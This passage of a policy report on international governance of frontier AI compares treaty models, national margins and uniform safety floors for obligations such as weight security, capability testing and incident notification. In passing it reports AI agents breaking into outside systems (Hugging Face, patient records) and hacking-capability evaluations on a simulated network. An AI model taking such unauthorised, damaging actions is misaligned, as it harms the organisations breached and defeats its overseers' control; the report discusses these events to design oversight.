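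Stauffacher also thinks that most countries will reject any treaty that seems designed to keep the technology from countries that don't already have it. He would therefore combine the safety duties with help in adapting open models, shared regional computing centres and public funding for open models. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty made a similar trade, offering peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and he concedes that much of the global South thinks the nuclear powers never kept their side of it. With AI, though, an open model capable enough to be useful may also be one that the binding core ought to restrict.

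### A treaty that lets each party choose how to cover companies

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for signature in September 2024. Parties must apply its principles to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must address the risks but can choose how, by declaring whether it will apply the treaty's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

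Three parties or signatories had made that choice by late October 2026, according to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Norway will apply the principles to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

This treaty provision gives states a wide margin of appreciation over the actors that build frontier models. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* quotes the analyst Nick Reiners, who thought the opt-in approach left the treaty not especially binding. That is a little harsh, because a party that chooses other measures must still address the risks and report within two years on what it has done. But each party supervises itself, and the treaty offers only negotiation if two parties disagree.

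The Convention is clearer than the AI Act about research on systems not yet available for use. It excludes such research unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would probably cover a test in which an agent stole patients' records. The Convention excludes national defence altogether, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

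The Convention is not yet in force. It has 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it by late October. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, and will take effect three to four months after that. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

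| Regime or proposal | Common core | Left to states | If a state falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO's technical standards | Differences, if notified | Others may refuse its aircraft |
| Banking | Minimum capital, with a surcharge for systemic banks | Stricter rules, and the treatment of domestic banks | A poor published grade |
| Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards for civilian frontier AI | Supervision of developers | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
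| Stauffacher | Binding rules on extreme risks | Deployment, content, data and industrial policy | No penalty specified |
| Framework Convention | Principles on rights and democracy | How to cover private companies | Discussion among the parties |

### The politics of late 2026

The leaders of Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. It asks companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

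The call's first signatories came from 20 countries, among them Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, and included the president of the European Commission. Four days later 26 countries supported it, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), but neither the United States nor China did. The call is good evidence of what importing countries want. It is also cautious, because the phrase "explore creating" does not commit any country to create anything.

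The American government had stated its position before the call appeared. In June an under-secretary of state, Jacob Helberg, urged countries to see AI first as an opportunity and second as something to restrict (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). News came on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to set up AI oversight bodies (Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026)). On 22 September President Trump told the UN that his country rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). He repeated the point at a summit in Shenzhen in November, but added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)).

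The heads of the two leading American developers, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, were going to the UN to ask for the oversight Trump had just rejected, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. The Nordic call resembles Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global AI body, according to Hallas (2026) in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. Xinhua also mentions that several American industry leaders had recently called for a coordinated slowdown.

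China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The Nordic call is addressed to UN members, so China may be closer to the signatories' position than its absence from the list suggests. But it is easy for China to accept oversight in principle while the United States is certain to block it. We won't know how much inspection China would tolerate until there is a text to sign.

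The United States has made narrow agreements with China directly. On 26 September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement on AI safety, but Bessent's account covers only military use. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 in Miami in mid-December.

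Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that on 9 November, Finland joined other governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies in a declaration in Paris. The signatories pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Their pledge resembles Stauffacher's voluntary second layer, although the binding core does not exist yet.

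### Whether it is too early for a treaty

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (apparently from 2025) that agreements made before powerful AI arrives will almost certainly fail. The United States gains little from a treaty because it builds most frontier models and can regulate them at home. Verification would require both great powers to let outsiders near systems they increasingly regard as strategic secrets, and smaller countries have no leverage.

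His best argument is that governments keep revising their view of what AI is for, and each revision reopens whatever they had agreed. The AI Act began as a technical law about products and nearly failed once politicians started to care about it. If diplomats begin a treaty in response to deepfakes, ministers may be worried about bioweapons or jobs by the time it reaches them.

Leicht expects governments to make narrow deals in a hurry after something goes wrong, and wants researchers to have short, modular texts ready. The events of 2026 fit his prediction quite well. Two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the US and China agreed on an incident channel, but the US refused to consider an institution.

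But waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for irreversible harms, such as the release of a dangerous model's weights. Preparation also helps governments react faster. They adopted the nuclear notification treaty so soon after Chernobyl partly because experts had already published guidelines on the subject.

One way around the timing problem, used in aviation, is to put the procedure in the treaty and the technical content somewhere easier to change. Trager and colleagues likewise separate the structure of their proposed organisation, which they think states could agree on within six months of a summit, from the standards it would later adopt. This would help with changing technology but do little about American opposition, because Washington objects to having an international structure at all. For now, the best use of effort is probably to draft narrow texts in advance, as Leicht advises. The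 drafts would still be useful if a later administration wanted something broader.

### Whether a club would leave most countries out

Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives. An agreement among a few rich states could impose standards on the rest without consulting them. The Basel Committee did much the same with its 1988 standard. A dozen countries wrote it, more than a hundred eventually adopted some version of it, and China joined the committee only in 2009.

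Trager and colleagues accept that a small group of countries may have to start, and would reserve seats on the new organisation's board for countries without frontier developers. The organisation could also monitor companies for states that cannot afford to. If the United States and China alone agreed on a good minimum standard, people in Kenya would be safer from catastrophic risks than under a treaty signed by every other country. But Kenyans would still have no say over which harms the standard covered, and the two governments might care more about attacks on their own networks than about whether a model gives safe medical advice in Swahili.

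### Whether a common minimum would protect incumbents

Large developers can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. A $20 million test takes less than 1% of annual revenue at a company that earns $3 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. Anthropic and OpenAI would presumably find the standards they are asking for easier to meet than a new competitor would. A trade ban on models from uncertified countries could also shut out cheaper Chinese rivals.

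Their interest in the outcome is a good reason not to let them write the details, even though it doesn't make their safety arguments wrong. The banking surcharge is a better model because it rises with a bank's importance to the system, so the largest banks face the strictest requirements. An AI agreement could similarly reserve the most expensive duties, such as outside evaluation, for the most capable models, and have a public body test smaller developers' models for free. A high compute threshold would exempt most new companies at first, but fewer would be exempt as ordinary training runs grew past it.

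## Which safety obligations need a uniform floor and which can vary

An agreement on frontier AI has to specify which duties every country must impose and which each country may decide for itself. The two European doctrines suggest six questions for sorting these duties. The combination is this report's own. No court has used all six together, and the conclusions they lead to have no legal force anywhere, including in the United States and China.

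### Six questions to ask of each obligation

- How much of the harm falls abroad? Subsidiarity considers the scale and effects of a problem. A state also has a weak claim to a margin of appreciation over risks to foreigners, because its officials know less about them and do not answer to them.
- Can anyone undo the harm? The margin narrows as a threat becomes more serious, and the Strasbourg court cited the risk of irreversible damage when it narrowed Switzerland's discretion over climate targets.
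- Does the country with the weakest rule decide how safe everyone is? If so, careful states cannot protect themselves alone, which meets the first condition of subsidiarity.
- Can developers easily escape the rule? This also bears on subsidiarity's first condition. After *Tobacco Advertising*, a lawmaker should have some evidence that developers are likely to try.
- Do countries disagree about values or only about facts? This comes from the margin of appreciation, which was wider for morals in *Handyside* than for the authority of the courts in the *Sunday Times* case.
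- Have national laws converged? This is the European consensus, which also belongs to the margin.

The answers play different roles in the decision, so they should not simply be counted. An obligation needs a common result if a failure would do much of its harm abroad and at least one other condition holds: the harm is irreversible, the weakest country determines the outcome, or developers can easily escape the obligation. A duty that prevents little harm itself may also need a floor if other floors depend on it. A real disagreement about values is a reason for national choice, unless the harm abroad would be both grave and permanent. Convergence mainly affects how soon governments could agree and how much an outlier has to explain its position.

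Countries that need the same result need a common method only if different methods would make the results impossible to compare or use, and only once someone has a method good enough to share. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that countries can coordinate without identical regulation, but that they need to attend to the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

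### When the weakest country decides

Suppose that five countries host frontier developers, and that each has some yearly chance, p, of letting a thief copy a dangerous model's weights. One theft anywhere exposes people everywhere. The chance of at least one theft in a year is

total risk = 1 − ∏(1 − p),

where ∏ means multiplying together the values for all the countries. Each (1 − p) is the chance that one country avoids a theft, so the product is the chance that they all do. The figures below are invented.

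| Situation | Four careful countries | Fifth country | Total risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1% each | 2% | 2.4% |
| The careful four halve their risk | 0.05% each | 2% | 2.2% |
| The fifth matches the others | 0.1% each | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Improving the fifth country cuts the total risk nearly ten times as much as halving the risk in all the others. If the rates stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 21% without that improvement and 5% with it.

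Economists, following Jack Hirshleifer, call this a weakest-link problem. In the strict version, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides, as when water comes in over the lowest part of a flood wall. The formula above is less strict. When the probabilities are small, the total is close to their sum, so precautions in the careful countries still reduce it. If all five countries had a risk of 0.5%, there would be no weakest link, and an improvement would be equally useful in any of them.

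The formula assumes that thefts in different countries are independent, but this matters little here. If all five countries used the same flawed security software and their failures always coincided, the total would be 2% instead of 2.4%. Treating each p as fixed is a bigger mistake, because some thieves will turn to the fifth country when the other four improve their security. If that raised the fifth country's risk from 2% to 2.2%, the total would return to 2.4%, cancelling the benefit of the other four countries' improvements.

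The formula is also a poor guide to which countries should sign. A country without a frontier developer has almost no model weights to steal, whatever its laws, so a hundred such countries could adopt a strict rule while barely changing the total risk of theft.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the least free riding when the smallest contribution decided the outcome. This makes sense because nobody can rely on others to make up a shortfall. The result is encouraging for AI only if the weakest country cares about the outcome and has the means to improve. A country has less reason to improve if most of the risk it creates falls on other countries.

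Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, are more worried about free riding, since states and companies can benefit from safety work that others pay for. Developers within a country have the same incentive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that a developer that secures its weights or restricts dangerous capabilities puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while society at large benefits.

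### Verdicts on eleven obligations

| Obligation | Harm abroad | Reversible | Weakest country decides | Easy to escape | Dispute | Laws converged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Much | No | Yes | Partly | Facts | Partly | Common result, free method |
| Dangerous-capability testing | Much | Not always | Yes | If tied to place | Facts | On the duty to assess | Common result and method for hacking; free method for biology, for now |
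| Control of internally deployed models | Much | Not always | Yes | Yes | Facts | Little | Common result, free method |
| Incident notice | Much | No, lost time stays lost | Partly | Yes | Facts | Partly | Common result and method |
| Release of weights | Much | No | Yes | Yes | Both | No | Common result above a danger line, free method |
| Compute thresholds | Indirect | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly facts | Partly | Common result and method |
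| Published frameworks | Indirect | Yes | No | Partly | Mostly facts | Mostly | Common result, free method |
| Whistleblower protection | Indirect | Partly | No | Partly | Mostly facts | Partly | Common result, free method |
| Liability | Some | Partly | No | Partly | Both | No | National choice |
| Content rules | Little | Mostly | No | Yes | Values | No | National choice |
| Public-sector and workplace use | Little | Mostly | No | No | Both | No | National choice |

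The case for a common method is clearest for incident notification, because a warning is useful only if the recipient gets it in time and understands it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to the timed alerts in the health regulations and the standard scale nuclear authorities use to classify incidents. With a shared scale, officials do not have to agree on what their terms mean during a crisis. Governments would give up very little by agreeing on a deadline, a reporting form and a contact point.

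Mengesha acknowledges that AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear ones. A break-in at a laboratory might begin as a cybersecurity problem and become a biosafety one. A scale based on what an agent reached and how much damage it did would suit such cases better than one based on the type of accident.

Tests of hacking capability need a common method, but testing in another field is not ready for one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies share a uniform floor and a way of measuring it. For hacking, it would use AISI's simulated company network, which takes 32 steps to break into. A model would need stronger safeguards once it broke all the way in using at most 100 million tokens per attempt. The first two models to do so were released in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Claude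 Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation.

OpenAI's policy had a threshold for hacking, so the company classified GPT-5.5 as high-risk and added safeguards. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's stronger model, triggered no safeguards because Anthropic's policy had no such threshold. Anthropic still limited access to selected partners, but it was free to do otherwise. A common floor would have made safeguards compulsory for both companies.

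The common method has to specify the number of attempts. Anterola and colleagues would apply their rule when the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. With the type of interval they use, a single success always meets that condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. If Alder required ten attempts and Birch fifty, the same model could easily pass in Alder and fail in Birch, even though both countries had adopted the same rule.

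For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet set a usable floor. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Leading models already score close to the maximum on questions about planning, while the later barriers are mostly physical or depend on laboratory skill. If an attacker has a 10% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of succeeding at each of two laboratory stages, the overall chance is one in 100,000. A model that raises the chance of planning correctly to 90% raises the overall chance ninefold, to about one in 11,000. A test of planning alone would detect that gain but would miss any help the model gave with laboratory work, which could matter far more.

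There have been too few biological attacks to check whether a test for biological risk predicts them accurately. All countries should therefore require testing for this risk, but keep their own methods until someone develops a better one.

Weight security is different because rules can mostly leave the method to the developer. Every country could require defences that withstand the same class of attacker, but let developers choose how to achieve that, such as with better hardware, fewer employees with access or slower connections. Requiring the same detailed methods everywhere would also help thieves, who would know what to expect at every company.

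The argument for a floor on internally deployed models is based on events like the Medicare breach. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) counts internal deployment among the least governed uses of AI, although companies often use their most capable models internally first. Mehta proposes estimating a model's potential for damage by multiplying its training compute, its autonomy and its reach into other systems. A model in a sealed test environment would score almost zero, but its reach can grow quickly, so Mehta sets a minimum value for reach. The 2026 break-ins support that precaution, because Anthropic had told its models they were offline when they were not.

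Nobody knows the best way to control AI agents, so countries should be free to try different methods. Their rules could all still ensure that a developer assesses an agent before giving it access to tools, keeps records of what it does and can stop it at any time.

Published frameworks and whistleblower protection mostly support the other duties. Regulators can check a developer's promises only if it has written them down, so every country should require a framework that an authority can inspect. Countries can differ on whether the framework must also be public. Employees should be able to report a serious danger to an authority without losing their jobs, because foreign governments depend on information that only insiders have. Each country can protect them through its own labour law.

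Liability is a harder case, because people abroad may be among the victims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that even well-governed states remain exposed, because other governments vary so much in their ability to audit and monitor AI. But legal systems have long disagreed about fault and damages, and compensation comes only after the harm. After a very large catastrophe it may not be paid at all, because the developer would be bankrupt. Liability rules can therefore vary if preventive duties are uniform and foreigners can sue on the same terms as citizens. Foreign claimants will also need evidence from abroad. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes standard procedures for collecting and sharing evidence, modelled on the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime.

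Countries can mostly set their own rules on content and on the use of AI in schools, offices and public agencies. If one country requires a human to decide every welfare claim and another accepts automated decisions with a right of appeal, people in the second country bear the consequences of its rule and can vote to change it.

### Comparison with an earlier ranking

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compares nine policy areas by how much states would gain from governing them internationally. Two of its four factors, cross-border externalities and regulatory arbitrage, closely match the questions about harm abroad and escape. The others are uneven governance capacity and interoperability, meaning how well rules and systems in different countries work together.

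They found strong benefits from internationalising model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk-management protocols, content provenance and oversight of companies that provide computing power. The first three match the verdicts on testing, incident notice and frameworks. Overseeing compute providers fits the verdict on thresholds, since cloud companies could check what developers report about their own training runs. Benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the project's partners, says these areas need national governance or less internationalisation.

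The two rankings seem to disagree on content. Dennis and colleagues put content provenance, the record of where an image or text came from, among the areas that gain most, but content rules are a national choice in the table above. Most of the disagreement disappears if the format of a provenance label is separated from the rules about using it. A hidden label on an AI-generated video is useless in Alder if Alder's software cannot read it, so a common format makes sense, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes developing one through existing standards bodies. But *Governing A.I. Across Borders* (Ajunwa and Chang, 2026) points out that verifying the origin of content involves constitutional protections for speech. Countries can use the same format and still decide for themselves when a speaker must apply it.

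Chip distribution would probably rank higher under the six questions than Dennis and colleagues rank it, because its effects fall abroad and one lax exporter can undermine the others. But it is a poor candidate for a uniform floor. Export controls partly determine which countries can compete, so governments lack a shared aim for a common rule to serve.

The six questions leave out uneven capacity, which Dennis and colleagues include. Capacity affects whether a country can carry out a duty more than whether the duty should be common. A government with no one to run a capability test needs help, or access to another country's results, more than it needs a stricter law. The nine areas, however, do not cover weight security, internal deployment and the publication of weights separately, and these are some of the hardest obligations to sort.

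### Open weights

The harm from publishing a dangerous model's weights would be permanent and mostly abroad, and one country could defeat the others' restrictions by allowing publication. Judged on those grounds alone, the release of weights would need the strictest common rule.

But many of the benefits of open models also fall abroad, and none of the six questions covers benefits. Governments also disagree, as a matter of values, about how much safety to give up for independence from foreign companies. The common rule should therefore only bar countries from letting developers publish weights above an agreed danger line, and leave each country to decide for itself below it.

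Anterola and colleagues tried to express such a line in dollars. They estimate that public online access to a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to cybercrime damage worldwide. To keep the added damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. Open weights could be worse than public online access, because users can remove the safeguards and build the model into their own tools.

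The researchers acknowledge that those figures rest largely on their own assumptions, and the figures leave out AI's help to defenders. If better defences prevented three quarters of the extra damage from phishing and other routine crime, about $31 billion would remain. By the standard of $1 billion in expected damage, even ordinary online access to the most advanced models is too dangerous, yet companies already sell it. Either the estimate is too high or governments tolerate far more damage than that. In both cases, a dollar threshold is a poor basis for a treaty, and a capability test would be easier to agree on.

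A common rule should compare every release with the same fixed starting point. Developers may argue that a release is dangerous only if it adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues find this idea of "marginal risk" in OpenAI's policy, and Mengesha notes that Anthropic may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but small increases compound. If each new open model is 5% more capable than the last and nobody objects to 5%, the tenth will be 63% more capable than the original.

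For hacking, a delay could achieve much of what a ban would. If every host country made developers wait two more months before publishing weights, the hospitals in the earlier example would finish patching their servers in time, and everyone could then have the model. Restrictions on a model that helps people make pathogens would have to last much longer, until vaccines, screening of DNA orders and other defences had improved, which could take years.

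Countries could still set their own rules on who may use restricted models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that company thresholds and compute laws cover what developers must do, but include little about who may obtain a capability. One country might let approved universities run restricted weights on supervised computers, while another allowed only online access for vetted users. Either approach would be acceptable if the weights did not leak.

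This is also the floor that governments are least likely to agree on soon. If one host country refused, the other countries' restrictions would help only for the few months that its developers needed to catch up.

### Thresholds that age

The two aims of a compute threshold conflict. The threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is to keep covering the same capability, but it has to rise as training runs grow if it is to keep exempting ordinary developers.

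Both lines in the table start at 10^26 operations. The first uses Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months, and the second uses Heim and Koessler's fourfold yearly growth.

| Time | Line that tracks the same capability | Line that tracks the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After one year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| After two years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

After two years the lines are 128 times apart, so no single number can serve both aims for long. A better arrangement would lower the compute line on a schedule and use it only to decide who has to run tests. The test results would then decide who owes the expensive duties, and a separate rule could exempt small companies based on revenue and spending. Countries would also have to count the same operations. If Alder includes the compute used to refine a model after its main training run and Birch does not,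 the same model can be above the line in Alder and below it in Birch.

Mehta suggests that officials review reporting rules at least once a year and have a faster procedure for emergencies. Mehta also wants requirements to tighten when AI progress speeds up, and immediately if a model crosses a danger threshold declared in advance. Both ideas would suit a treaty whose technical annex governments can change more easily than its main text.

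Mehta's proposal also measures a model's autonomy and reach against the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day, which is riskier for this purpose. The comparison helps a regulator decide where to send its inspectors, but a model does not become harmless because newer ones overtake it. A model that can break into a hospital's network today can still do so in two years unless the hospital has improved its defences.

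Anterola and colleagues address a similar danger in their proposal on AI that speeds up AI research. They would require extra measures if a company's progress ran at five times the old trend for at least three months. They insist on measuring that trend over a fixed past period, because a moving baseline would rise with the acceleration and progress might never reach the threshold. By their calculation, Mythos Preview's gains over a model released 134 days earlier were 2.7 times Anthropic's old pace, which is below the threshold.

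### One mistake copied everywhere

A mistake in a common rule affects every country at once, and Bengio and colleagues list less regulatory experimentation as one drawback of international coordination.

Suppose five countries each run their own test for a certain danger, and each test misses it one time in five. If the tests fail independently, a developer that has to pass all five will get the danger past them about once in 3,000 times, compared with one time in five for a single common test. Real tests share methods and therefore blind spots, so five would be less reliable than this calculation suggests, but relying on only one would still be a serious loss.

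That is a strong argument against full harmonisation but a weaker one against a floor, because a floor lets countries add to the common test. In the example, adding one independent test would cut the failure rate to one in 25 and cost far less than adding four. The common test should also expire on a fixed date unless governments renew it.

The objection is strongest for obligations that rest on weak science. If governments had agreed on a biological test based on planning questions, every country would now rely on a test on which leading models score close to the maximum. The verdict on biological testing therefore leaves the method open, even though the harm is among the worst.

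### Whether anyone can measure the results

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025) and found several reasons to doubt that formal standards bodies can keep up. ISO, the main international body, takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard. If frontier training compute grew fourfold a year, it would increase eightfold in 18 months and 64-fold in 36. Big technology companies can pay people to work on standards full-time, while experts from civil society struggle to find a few hours a week.

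Their case study was fairness in language models, where countries disagree about both the goal and how to measure it. One interviewee said it would be illegal in Britain to use a standard based on an American rule of thumb that detects hiring discrimination by comparing selection rates between groups. That supports letting each country set its own workplace rules. It is less relevant to whether a model can break into a network, since Britain and the United States would both recognise a break-in.

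Speed is a problem for safety rules too. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that formal bodies concentrate on established practices, and that AI safety institutes and industry groups write the detailed specifications for newer problems. A treaty could work similarly, with governments agreeing on the required result and national institutes updating the test for it. Industry groups should have less influence over a safety floor than over most specifications, because their members would be writing the tests they have to pass.

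Poor measurement can also stop governments from agreeing. Mengesha cites experiments, modeled on climate negotiations, in which players had to contribute enough to avoid a shared disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it. Governments may therefore do better with a somewhat arbitrary threshold that everyone can check, such as one full break-in on an agreed network, than with a more accurate but unverifiable estimate.

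### Floors without enforcement

Written commitments can leave a company free to do almost anything. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's policy does not reliably protect the public, and notes that Australian government departments increasingly use a Microsoft product built on OpenAI's models. Anterola and colleagues concede that their hacking floor is not yet enforceable, because no authority can both demand the necessary audits from every company and punish failures.

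The difficulty of enforcing a uniform floor matters more for some obligations than for others. Importing countries can enforce a testing floor by refusing models that have not met it, if they are willing to go without them. Incident notification is harder to enforce but takes little effort, and a government that was not warned will complain loudly when it finds out.

Mengesha thinks that developers, cloud companies and governments could coordinate considerably better if they shared their plans, even without a legal commitment. Each would file a plan with a public authority setting out what it would do if particular things went wrong. They might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. This would give them a financial reason to keep their promises, although the bond would have to be very large to matter to a leading developer.

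Importing countries have the least power over weight security and internal deployment, because they cannot inspect a foreign company's servers. They could require good security from companies that sell in their markets, but that would not affect a developer that sells nothing there. For these duties, Blomquist and colleagues rightly insist that shared responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the leading AI states and developers. Unless the United States and China write the floor into their own law and enforce it, an agreement signed by every other country will do little to protect anyone from a model that its developer uses only internally.
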